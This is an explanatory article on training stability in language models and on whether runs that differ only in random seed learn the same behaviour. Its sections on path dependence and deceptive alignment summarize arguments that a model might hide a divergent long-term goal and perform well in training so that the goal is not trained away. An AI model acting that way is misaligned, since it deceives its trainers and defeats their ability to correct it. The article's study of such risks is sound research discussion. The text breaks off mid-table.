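# Training stability and whether AI systems learn the same goals each time

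## What is training stability, and why might it matter for an AI's goals?

Training stability is the tendency of a neural network's training to finish without breaking down, across a reasonable range of settings. Engineers want it mostly because large training runs are extremely expensive and some of them fail. It may also matter for AI safety, because a developer who trains the same kind of system twice would like to know whether both systems will pursue the same goals and keep to the same limits. Steadier training might make the result more repeatable, but this is uncertain because "stable" has several meanings and most of the engineering evidence concerns only one of them.

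### How a training run works

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A language model has billions of them. Training starts from random weights. The network processes a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss measures how badly it did. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, averaged over the text. The loss on a token is about 1.39, in units called nats, if the model gave the right token a probability of one quarter, and zero if the model was certain of it.

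Calculus then supplies the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. In its simplest form one such gradient step is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

where θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss on the current batch, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A very small learning rate wastes computing time. A very large one throws the weights past the low ground they were heading for. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps, and the optimizers in common use refine this formula considerably.

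A recipe is everything the developer chooses about training: the data, the network's architecture, the optimizer, the order of the stages, and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate and the batch size. In one recipe from *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026), training lasted 20,000 steps, with about 260,000 tokens in each batch. The learning rate rose linearly over the first 2,000 steps, a phase called warmup, then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak.

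A run is one complete execution of a recipe, and it produces one trained model. Two runs of the same recipe usually differ in their random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Using the same seed may not remove every difference, since the chips that do the arithmetic can add some variation.

Training a modern AI assistant has two broad stages. Pretraining, the long stage on broad text, produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant, for example by training it on good answers or by rewarding answers that people prefer. Developers don't write a goal into the weights at either stage. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main post-training methods all work by changing the data from which the model effectively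 learns, and so affect the structure that forms inside it only indirectly.

### Three meanings of stability

Optimization stability means the loss falls without serious interruption over a wide range of hyperparameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a loss spike as a sharp, transient jump in an otherwise smoothly falling curve. Divergence is a worse interruption, in which the loss rises and stays up. Zhang, Garg and colleagues counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous minimum for at least 600 consecutive steps. A rise of 0.5 nats means the model's typical probability for the correct token has dropped by about 40 percent.

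Chance affects optimization stability too. In one of their examples, four runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights differed only in the random seed, on data that contained 15 percent random noise. Two runs diverged, and a third spiked and recovered. On clean data, none of their 20 seeds diverged at any model size. So optimization stability is better thought of as a failure rate across runs than as something a single training curve can show.

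When developers report that training was stable, they are normally referring to the training loss. The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) calls training stability a "first-class" requirement and offers as evidence a loss curve with a single spike. Studies of stability in language models have also looked mainly at the training loss, according to *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025).

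Trajectory stability concerns whether a small change to a run alters where it ends up. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured it by copying a partly trained network, slightly changing the copy's weights, and training both networks to the end on the same data in the same order. One way they compared the results was the loss barrier, which is the rise in loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. If there is no rise, the networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss, while a high barrier means they lie in different basins. A run can converge well and still be unstable in this sense. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the two networks to different basins, although both ended up performing about equally well.

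Good performance also doesn't guarantee that a training run will withstand a disturbance. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) applied a single sudden increase in the learning rate to three algorithms that had reached comparable scores on a simulated running task. One collapsed and never recovered, while the other two continued.

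Behavioural reproducibility matters most for safety. It means that separate runs of the same training recipe produce models that act alike, including on inputs that differ systematically from the training data (out of distribution). The runs do not have to end in the same basin, because reordering a layer's neurons, along with their connections, moves the weights a long way without changing the network's behaviour.

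A training recipe can have optimization stability but lack behavioural reproducibility. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer geography questions. Each question comes with the user's own guess, and because of an oversight in data collection, the guess is always right. Two rules fit the data perfectly: "give the true answer" and "repeat the user's guess". The developer runs the recipe six times, each with a different random seed. All six loss curves fall smoothly to the same low value, and all six models score perfectly on held-out questions from the same dataset. But when real users guess that Sydney is the capital of Australia, two of the models correct them and four agree.

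Training runs could approach two kinds of basin, and the developer could not have detected this from the loss curves. Each run may even have had trajectory stability for most of its length, so that a small change halfway through would still have left it heading for the same basin.

The general name for this problem is underspecification, which means that several models fit the training data and objective equally well but behave differently elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors with similar expected loss on data like the training data. They distinguish this from the more familiar failure in which the data favour a wrong rule, where one would expect every run to show the same defect. Underspecification instead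 produces variation between runs, which they found in applications from medical imaging to language processing. More data of the same kind would not fix the geography model, which would need questions on which the two rules disagree.

An inductive bias is a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. If the training process had a strong enough bias towards repeating the guess, all six models would do so. The recipe would then be perfectly reproducible but would produce a bad model every time.

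### What counts as a goal

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues define alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants it to do. Trying is hard to observe, so "goal" here means a consistent pattern of choices in new situations. For example, a model has the goal of agreeing with users if it keeps agreeing when the topic changes and when agreeing makes the answer worse. A value, such as honesty or a refusal to help with violence, is the same sort of pattern but holds across many kinds of task. One strange answer is not enough to show that a model has a particular goal or value.

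Researchers measure behaviour because they can compare it across many models. Goals remain difficult to read directly from a model's weights, and two models with the same goal may store it differently. But behaviour is an imperfect measure of goals, because a test covers only the situations its designers thought to include. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that testing alone therefore cannot give adequate assurance about widely deployed systems, and that researchers should also study models' internal structure.

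The way researchers summarize results can also hide differences. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that studies across many seeds usually treat whatever is specific to one seed as noise. On average, the six geography models correct a third of their users' mistakes, but no individual model corrects a third, and a company that trains once will get one of the two kinds that do exist.

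### The path-dependence argument

The argument connecting these matters to alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) comes largely from *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022), a post on the Alignment Forum. It defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training process. At the high extreme, the circuits (parts of a network that do a particular job) that form early last until the end of training and affect what can form later, and which ones form varies from run to run. At the low extreme, better circuits replace the early ones later in training, and similar runs produce much the same model whatever happened along the way.

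High and low path dependence each have advantages. If path dependence is high, researchers who can examine a model's goals only halfway through training, when it is still fairly simple, have a good chance of finding goals that the finished model will still have. Early interventions, such as a small amount of human feedback, are also more powerful because their effects persist. However, two laboratories that follow broadly the same approach but differ in the details might get models with different goals, so a method that worked in one would have to be copied very exactly in the other. Hebbar and Hubinger suggest this may be less of a problem if alignment and capability depend on the same details, because a bad copy would then also perform badly and people would notice.

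When path dependence is low, a late reorganization of the model can make a mid-training check worthless and undo an early intervention, but one laboratory's result is a good guide to another's. This consistency is desirable only if the shared result is good.

Hebbar and Hubinger did not claim to know which picture is right. They grouped several properties under one name because they guessed that the properties go together. They left open whether making a model more predictable from its own earlier stages makes it less predictable from other runs. A training process might have both kinds of predictability. In the geography case, every run would then settle early on the same rule and keep it.

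In a comment on the post, Robert Kirk doubted that a single answer holds for all of machine learning. He wrote that some training processes are probably highly path-dependent and others not, so path dependence is a property of a particular process, and developers can choose a process partly for how path-dependent it is. Hubinger agreed. Kirk also noted that anyone who claims low path dependence has a heavy burden of proof, since they must show that two models with different weights are equivalent on practically all inputs, and one clear disagreement is enough to refute the claim.

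Two other commenters disagreed about path dependence, though mainly over what the term covers. One would have bet on almost none, because results in the field replicate. The other described a small network trained on toy data, where penalising large weights for only about the first 100 steps affected the network's decisions for at least 5,000 more. On this view, nearly every ordinary run might reach the same result even though a deliberate early intervention leads to a different one. Behavioural reproducibility concerns ordinary runs, and we can infer little from it about deliberate interventions.

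### Deceptive alignment

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) applies the distinction to an extreme case of underspecification. A deceptively aligned model has a long-term goal other than the intended one, and it performs well in training to keep that goal from being trained away. Because it behaves the same during training as a model with the intended goal, inductive bias determines which of the two training produces. Hubinger makes the argument separately for high and low path dependence.

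If path dependence is high, whether a model becomes deceptive depends on the order in which it learns things. Early in training, it picks up rough proxies for the intended goal. Perfecting them takes many small steps with shrinking returns, and Hubinger expects the model to understand its own training before those steps are complete. Once it does, a small change that turns a rough proxy into a long-term goal greatly improves performance, because the model then has a reason to do whatever training rewards. If path dependence is low, the outcome depends only on properties of the finished algorithms, such as simplicity and speed. A bias towards simple algorithms favours deception, because a deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, whereas an aligned model needs a full specification of the intended one. A bias towards fast algorithms works against deception, because a deceptive model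 has to do extra reasoning, but Hubinger doubts that this bias is strong enough to prevent it.

He concludes that deception is the likely default under both high and low path dependence, which he treats as ends of a continuum. This is an argument from plausibility, and others reject it. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that deceptive alignment depends on four foundational properties, including goal-directed behaviour, and puts its chance below one percent. The distinction between high and low path dependence matters in practice even for someone unsure which author is right. With high path dependence, researchers could inspect the early proxies and correct them before the model became deceptive. With low path dependence, a training recipe that produced one deceptive model would probably produce others.

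### The hypothesis

If developers can choose how path-dependent their training is, they might do so with the techniques they already use to prevent spikes and divergence. Kwok and colleagues found that a longer warmup, one such technique, improved trajectory stability, though it did not remove the instability near the start. But D'Amour and colleagues warn that choices made for trainability, such as the initialization or the schedule of step sizes, can determine real-world behaviour in unpredictable ways even when performance on familiar data stays the same. A stabilizing technique might therefore change which rule a model tends to learn without making different runs more likely to learn the same one.

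Techniques that make training more stable may also make what a model learns more consistent from one run to the next. To test this hypothesis, a researcher could train many models with a given technique and many without it, each from a different random seed, until both groups reach the same loss. The researcher would then compare how differently the models within each group behave in situations unlike the training data. If the hypothesis is right, the models trained with the technique should behave more alike.

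## How do normalization, warmup and optimizer changes keep training from failing?

Most stabilizing techniques keep either the numbers inside a network or the size of its training steps within a range where gradient descent works. Much of the evidence about them comes from *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, in which Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced two failures of very large training runs in models small enough to study with little compute.

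Their models were transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds a correction to the vector, and engineers call this running sum the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers work on each token separately. After the last layer, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

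### Attention logits that grow too large

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by two weight matrices, W_q and W_k, to get a query q and a key k. The attention logit between tokens i and j measures how well the query of one matches the key of the other:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where d_h is the number of entries in each query or key, often 128. The softmax function then turns the logits into weights that sum to one:

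$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{z_{im}}}$$

The layer's output for token i is an average, weighted by these weights, of information from the tokens that i attends to. A layer usually has several "heads" that do this in parallel, each with its own queries and keys.

Suppose the attention logits for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If training then makes all the queries and keys three times longer, the logits rise ninefold, to 18, 9 and 0, and the first token's weight rises to 0.9999. The derivative of a weight p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), so for the first token it falls from 0.22 to 0.00012, a factor of about 1,800. If the head is attending to the wrong token, the gradient is now so small that training can barely correct it.

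Wortsman and colleagues found that attention logits grew because the queries and keys got longer, not because they pointed more nearly the same way. In the runs they compared, every model whose largest attention logit passed 10,000 diverged. They also forced the logits of a model with 10 million weights to chosen levels. Its loss began to worsen at around 1,000, and at 10,000 it did worse than a model with no attention or feed-forward layers.

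Saturation of the softmax is probably not the whole explanation, because the same instability appeared when softmax was replaced with a function that treats each logit separately. Large logits also don't always make training fail. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports logits of up to about 4,800 in a few heads of a finished model with 7 billion weights. Further training changed that maximum by no more than 1 percent, so a model can apparently tolerate extreme logits in a few heads if those logits have stopped growing.

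Normalization is the main defence. The version in most large language models, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root mean square:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_j = \gamma_j \, \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where d is the length of the vector, γ is a learned scale and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With γ set to 1, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0.85, 1.13), and so does (300, 400). The older layer normalization also subtracts the mean first. Either way, a layer receives inputs of a steady size however large the residual stream has become.

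Where the normalization goes also matters. The original transformer normalized the sum after every layer F, while most language models now normalize only what the layer reads:

$$\text{post-norm: } x_{l+1} = \text{Norm}(x_l + F(x_l)) \qquad \text{pre-norm: } x_{l+1} = x_l + F(\text{Norm}(x_l))$$

Pre-norm leaves the residual stream unnormalized, so part of the gradient can travel from the top of the network to the bottom without any layer rescaling it. This makes deep networks easier to train, but the stream can grow in magnitude from layer to layer.

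Neither arrangement limits the attention logits, because W_q and W_k act after the normalization and can grow without bound. Query-key normalization (QK-norm) therefore normalizes the queries and keys themselves:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\text{Norm}(q_i) \cdot \text{Norm}(k_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

If we ignore the learned scales, each normalized vector has length √d_h, so no logit can exceed √d_h, which is about 11 when d_h is 128. Tripling the queries and keys would no longer change the logits. Wortsman and colleagues took the method from work on an image model with 22 billion weights, where the problem had appeared at full scale.

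### Output logits that drift

The final softmax has a different weakness. It gives token i the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{y_j}$$

and adding the same number to every logit y leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 are equivalent to −998, −999 and −1,000, so the ordinary loss does nothing to hold them in place. But a computer stores numbers with limited precision. In bfloat16, a common format for training, neighbouring numbers just below 1,000 are 4 apart, and rounding can wipe out the differences between the second set of logits.

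In models trained without weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, Wortsman and colleagues saw the output logits become very negative late in training, and the loss diverged. The remedy, z-loss, adds a small penalty:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + 10^{-4} (\log Z)^2$$

The penalty is about 0.0006 for the first set of logits and almost 100 for the second. The penalty solved the problem at every model size tested, and weight decay was also enough in the larger models. Developers still add z-loss as a precaution. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026), which describes a small Spanish-language model, calls it "cheap insurance" against trouble with bfloat16.

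### Steps that are too large

A single weight is enough to show why large steps cause divergence. Let the loss be ½hθ², where h is the curvature, or how sharply the valley bends. One gradient step then gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta h)\,\theta_{\text{old}}$$

With curvature h = 10 and a learning rate of 0.05, each step halves the weight, which soon approaches the minimum. At a learning rate of 0.25, each step multiplies the weight by −1.5, so it overshoots the minimum by more each time. The weight diverges when the learning rate η is above 2/h, which is 0.2 here.

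A real network has a different curvature in every direction, and the sharpest direction sets the limit. The curvature also changes during training. As Wortsman and colleagues explain in their review of earlier work, it tends to rise until the learning rate is too large for it. The loss may then spike while the weights bounce into a flatter region, where training continues. Warmup allows this adjustment to happen while the steps are still small:

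$$\eta_t = \eta_{\max} \, \frac{t}{T_w} \quad \text{for } t \le T_w$$

where t is the step number and T_w is the length of the warmup.

Adam, for years the standard optimizer for language models, gives another reason for caution at the start. For each weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square, and it divides one by the root of the other:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

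$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t \, \frac{m_t / (1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v_t / (1-\beta_2^t)} + \epsilon}$$

The division lets weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. AdamW is Adam with a separate weight-decay term.

The factors 1 − β^t are Adam's bias correction. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and v usually takes longer to catch up. With the common defaults β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 and a constant gradient, leaving out the correction would make the first step about three times too large and the tenth more than six times too large. The original optimizer for the language model BERT left it out. Even with the correction, the first step moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate in a direction that depends on a single batch, so warmup keeps steps small while they are based on little data.

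Adam can also take an oversized step later in training. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time and suddenly jumps to 100. With β₂ = 0.999, v rises slowly and the weight moves by 3.3 times the learning rate. With β₂ = 0.95, v rises much faster and the weight moves by only half the learning rate. This may be why several groups have found that lowering β₂ removes loss spikes, and why large runs often use 0.95.

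Gradient clipping deals with the same jump directly. If the length of the whole gradient exceeds a threshold c, the optimizer shortens it and keeps its direction:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

Adam already cancels the overall scale of the gradients, so clipping matters mainly for batches with unusually large gradients. In the largest *K2-Horizon* model, with 375 billion weights, clipping at a threshold of 1 affected about 1.5 percent of steps in the first phase of pretraining and 0.5 percent in the second.

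Adam's ε causes the opposite problem by making steps too small. If a weight's gradient is steadily 10⁻⁸, the step is half its intended size when ε is also 10⁻⁸, the usual default, and about a hundredth of it when ε is 10⁻⁶. Gradients become this small in large models, partly because the growing residual stream of a pre-norm network reduces the gradient passing back through the final normalization. Wortsman and colleagues improved the loss of a model with 4.8 billion weights by lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵. Raising it to 10⁻⁶ made training diverge.

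### Choosing a learning rate for a larger model

A developer cannot afford to test many learning rates on a huge model, and the best rate for a small model may be wrong for a large one. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. A neuron with 4,096 inputs has 16 times as many weights as one with 256, and the changes to those weights tend to push its output in the same direction, so the output moves about 16 times as far.

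Maximal update parametrization (muP) compensates by scaling the learning rate of each internal weight matrix with the inverse of its width:

$$\eta_d = \eta_{\text{base}} \, \frac{d_{\text{base}}}{d}$$

Here d is the number of inputs and d_base is the number in the small model on which the developer tuned the learning rate. The full method also changes the initialization and the scaling of attention. In tests by Wortsman and colleagues, muP kept the best learning rate constant as models grew. It did not improve the loss or widen the range of learning rates that worked, and models at high learning rates still needed QK-norm.

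Developers also fit their own rules to small experiments. *K2-Horizon* found that the best learning rate was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of weights in use, and followed that rule from 0.9 billion weights up to the largest model.

### Testing stability in small models

Wortsman and colleagues found that a small model fails in the same ways as a large one if its learning rate is high enough. They trained each design at seven peak learning rates, from 0.0003 to 0.3, and summarized the results as learning-rate sensitivity:

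$$S = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\min(\ell(\eta), \ell_0) - \ell^*\big]$$

Here ℓ(η) is the final validation loss at learning rate η, ℓ* is the lowest loss across the seven rates, and ℓ₀ is the loss before training. The minimum limits how much a failed run can raise the average, which a single divergence could otherwise make meaningless.

For instance, suppose the loss before training is 10.4, five of the rates give final losses of 3.2, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.3, and the runs at the two highest rates diverge. The sensitivity is about 2.2. If a stabilizing technique lowers the final losses of those two runs to 3.4 and 3.6, the sensitivity falls to about 0.23, although the best loss is still 3.0.

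With QK-norm and z-loss, small models trained successfully across the full three orders of magnitude of learning rate, and one with 1.2 billion weights trained at a rate of 0.3. Without QK-norm, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. Longer warmup further reduced sensitivity to the learning rate, especially in the larger models. Making the strength of weight decay independent of the learning rate also reduced sensitivity, while doubling the batch size or the number of steps made little difference. Even with QK-norm, sensitivity rose with model size, and it rose faster with added depth than with added width.

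The researchers also used the small models to predict a failure in a larger one. They plotted the largest attention logit against model size and extended the curve, which implied that a model with 4.8 billion weights would be unstable at a learning rate of 0.01 without QK-norm. When they trained that model, it diverged, with logits close to the predicted value. This is good evidence that the method can predict instability in larger models, at least for the slow divergence they studied. They did not focus on sudden loss spikes, which cause much of the trouble in recent runs.

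### What the largest open runs use

Several of the largest open models of 2025 and 2026 use an optimizer called Muon for most of their weights and keep AdamW for the rest. Adam treats every weight separately, whereas Muon works on a whole weight matrix. If M is the running average of a matrix's gradients, linear algebra can factor it as

$$M = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

where Σ lists how strongly M acts in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Muon replaces every one of those strengths with 1 and uses UVᵀ, suitably scaled, as the update. If the strengths were 10 and 0.1, both directions now move equally far. An exact factorization would be slow, so developers approximate the result with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

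Muon often learns more from the same amount of text, but it can make attention logits grow steadily. Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, dealt with this in a model with a trillion weights by adding a rule called QK-Clip. According to the developer's own page, by Kimi, training checks the largest attention logit S after each step and computes a factor from a threshold τ:

$$s = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{S}\right), \qquad W_q \leftarrow s^{\alpha} W_q, \qquad W_k \leftarrow s^{1-\alpha} W_k$$

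With a threshold of 100, a largest logit of 400 and α = ½, the rule halves both matrices, which returns the logit to 100. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) adds that the rule acts on each head separately so that it disturbs the other heads as little as possible. A Chinese-language commentary, *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), reports that the rule acted at least once on 12.7 percent of heads in the first 70,000 steps and was not needed after that. Bai and colleagues trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

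Clipping has worked poorly in some experiments. *Musec* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports tests of Muon with QK-Clip on three small language models at a very high learning rate. Two failed to converge, and the third ended with a much worse loss. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that in early experiments a clipping rule shrank a shared key matrix faster than training could restore it, until its weights approached zero.

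Other developers control the logits through the architecture. According to *VectraYX-Nano*, the open model families OLMo and Gemma use QK-norm, which normalizes queries and keys. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights, trained with Muon on 33 trillion tokens. This model also normalizes queries and keys, which lets it train without QK-Clip. Its training uses 2,000 warmup steps and sets ε to 10⁻²⁰ for the weights that AdamW still updates.

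DeepSeek-V4's training was still unstable. The model is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router sends each token to a few of the many feed-forward "experts" in a layer. The developers traced the loss spikes to extreme values in these layers, which routing seemed to make worse. Returning to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) helped only for a while. Limiting certain values inside the experts to a fixed range worked, as did temporarily choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the weights after a spike. The developers say they do not fully understand why either remedy works.

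Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, adapted the small-scale method of Wortsman and colleagues to study loss spikes. They trained a 25-billion-weight model at constant learning rates of two and four times the best value and counted the steps on which the loss jumped more than 0.1 above its recent median. At four times the best rate, the loss spiked on 183 of every 10,000 steps with their previous design and AdamW, and on none with Muon and a new gate that rescales what each layer reads from the residual stream. In a separate test that changed only the gate, using AdamW at three times the best rate, spikes fell from 32 to 3.2 per 10,000 steps. The full 125-billion-weight model then trained with no spikes and without QK-Clip.

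Researchers used some of the new stability to train with larger batches and higher learning rates. This complicates the hypothesis that stabilizers make learning more repeatable, because a developer who adds a stabilizer may also increase the step size, and a comparison of old and new recipes would then mix the two effects.

The *K2-Horizon* team published the most detailed record of failures. They used AdamW, clipping and warmup for all six of their models, but had to return the largest to an earlier checkpoint 40 times. In one case the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. They restarted from a checkpoint just before the jump, but the loss spiked again in five of the six attempts that reached the same point. Training got past it only after they went back 3,500 steps.

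Of the 376 spikes they counted in the pretraining of that model, 222 occurred in stretches of training they later discarded, so a loss curve of the finished run would leave out more than half of the spikes. Their statistical test also flags much smaller jumps than the test Qiu and colleagues used, so spike counts from different laboratories are not comparable. Because people decide when to rewind training and how far, a second team following the same written recipe would probably not produce the same sequence of training steps.

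### What these studies compare

Learning-rate sensitivity measures only how the final loss varies across learning rates, not across seeds. The reports on large models add benchmark scores, but each finished model comes from one full training run, so there is no second model to compare its behaviour with. *EnergyCal* (2026), a study of loss spikes under Muon, repeats its comparison from three different initializations, but it measures stability by the number and size of the spikes, the highest training loss and the final validation loss. None of these would show whether the three initializations led to models that act differently.

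Qiu and colleagues found two cases in which models with similar pretraining losses behaved differently after post-training. In the first, they removed word-order information from some attention layers. This made little difference during pretraining, but after post-training the altered model was much more likely to keep generating text without stopping. In the second, they let each layer read only part of the residual stream. Pretraining loss and benchmark scores hardly moved, but the model was clearly worse after post-training. Both experiments changed the architecture, so they don't measure how much two seeds of one recipe differ, but they show that pretraining measurements can miss a difference that later affects how a model behaves.

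## How differently do models generalize when only the random seed changes?

Models trained from one recipe with different random seeds usually get almost the same score on questions like those in their training data, but they can differ widely on unfamiliar questions. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower task) 100 copies of BERT, an early language model that Google had pretrained to fill in missing words. The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 runs used the same data and pretrained weights, and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small output layer.

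On held-out examples from the same dataset, MNLI, every model scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. The models also mostly agreed on individual examples, with two models giving the same answer 93.1 percent of the time on average. Of the 9,815 examples, there were 6,526 that all 100 models got right and 526 that all 100 got wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the same models on HANS, which is designed to detect a particular shortcut. A model can do well on MNLI by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, but HANS includes pairs for which this assumption fails. For example, "The judge thanked the nurse" does not imply "The nurse thanked the judge", though both use the same words. On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. The models were fairly consistent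 on the rest of HANS, and nearly all the variation came from sentences on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

So chance partly determined which of two rules a model learned from MNLI, as it did with the geography questions that included the user's guess. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the loss has many low points where training is about equally likely to settle (later work did find models with different strategies in separate basins). They proposed stronger inductive biases as a remedy, but these would help only if they favoured the right rule.

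### Stereotypes and damaged photographs

McCoy and colleagues could not measure the effect of the pretraining seed because all 100 of their models shared one set of pretrained weights. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each one 20 times. When they repeated the HANS test, both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the results.

They call HANS and similar tests "stress tests", which use specially chosen inputs to check behaviour the ordinary score does not cover. Some compare subgroups within the test data, such as patients with different skin types. Others change the whole dataset, for instance by adding simulated snow to photographs. A third kind changes one detail of an input to check whether the output changes when it should not.

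D'Amour and colleagues used this last method to measure gender stereotypes. They fine-tuned the models to score how similar two sentences are, then compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". A model that does not link the occupation to a gender should give both pairs the same score. For each model, the researchers calculated the correlation, across many occupations, between the gap in the two scores and the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, while their agreement with human ratings on the ordinary test ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90.

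The results were similar on a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0 and 96.5 percent, while the correlation with occupational statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations, so fine-tuning had not erased differences that began in pretraining. On both tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to stereotyping, so a developer who kept the most accurate of the 100 models would have had little control over how stereotyped it was.

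Image classifiers varied in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the damaged ones. A stronger classifier, pretrained on about 300 million images, still showed this problem. Across 30 fine-tuning runs, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs but 1.9 points when the contrast was altered.

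These results make it risky to draw conclusions about a training recipe from one trained model. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the artifact (one set of weights) from the procedure, or recipe, that produced it. The researchers released 25 versions of BERT, each with its own initial weights and data order, so that others could test claims about the recipe. They also provided a statistical method that repeatedly resamples both the seeds and the test examples, and uses the variation between samples to put a margin of error on the recipe's average result. This method is well suited to deciding whether one recipe is better than another on average, but not to predicting the result of a single run.

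### How much of the variation is real?

Some apparent differences between runs are only noise from the test. Jordan (2023) makes the best case for this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy on the 10,000 test images. But when he split those images into two halves, the runs in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so the best seeds had mostly been lucky with the particular images in the test.

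Jordan therefore separates test-set variance from distribution-wise variance. Test-set variance is how much the score varies between runs on one fixed set of examples. Distribution-wise variance is how much the score would vary if the test had unlimited examples from the same source, so it measures real differences in accuracy between models.

Suppose a test has 10,000 images. Every run gets the same 9,000 right and has an independent 50 percent chance of getting each of the other 1,000 right. The average score is 95 percent. The number of errors has a variance of 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 250, so its standard deviation is about 16 images, or 0.16 percentage points. Among thousands of runs, some will be more than a percentage point apart. But every run would score 95 percent on an unlimited test, so the distribution-wise variance is zero.

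Now suppose that every run gets the same 9,900 images right, and the other 100 all show cats in the dark. Half the runs have learned to recognize such cats and get all 100 right, while the other half get all 100 wrong. The standard deviation is now 50 images, or 0.5 points. A new test would give nearly the same standard deviation, because the models differ in what they have learned.

What separates the two cases is whether a run's errors go together. Jordan's estimate of the distribution-wise variance uses this fact:

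$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{Var}(\text{err}_S) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Var}(\text{err}_i)\right)$$

Here n is the number of test examples, err_S is a run's error rate on the whole test, and err_i is 1 if the run gets example i wrong and 0 otherwise. Both variances are across runs. The sum is the variance the score would have if all errors were independent, and subtracting it leaves the part that comes from shared errors. The formula gives zero for the first case and a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for the second.

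If the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks made independent errors, the standard deviation would be 0.145 points. The observed value was 0.149, so the real differences between runs were tiny, as the first rows of this table show. The ImageNet figures come from 1,000 runs of one recipe. The BERT figures come from fine-tuning two sizes of BERT to recognize paraphrases, 1,000 times each.

| Model and test | Distribution-wise standard deviation (percentage points) |
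|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, ordinary test | 0.033 |
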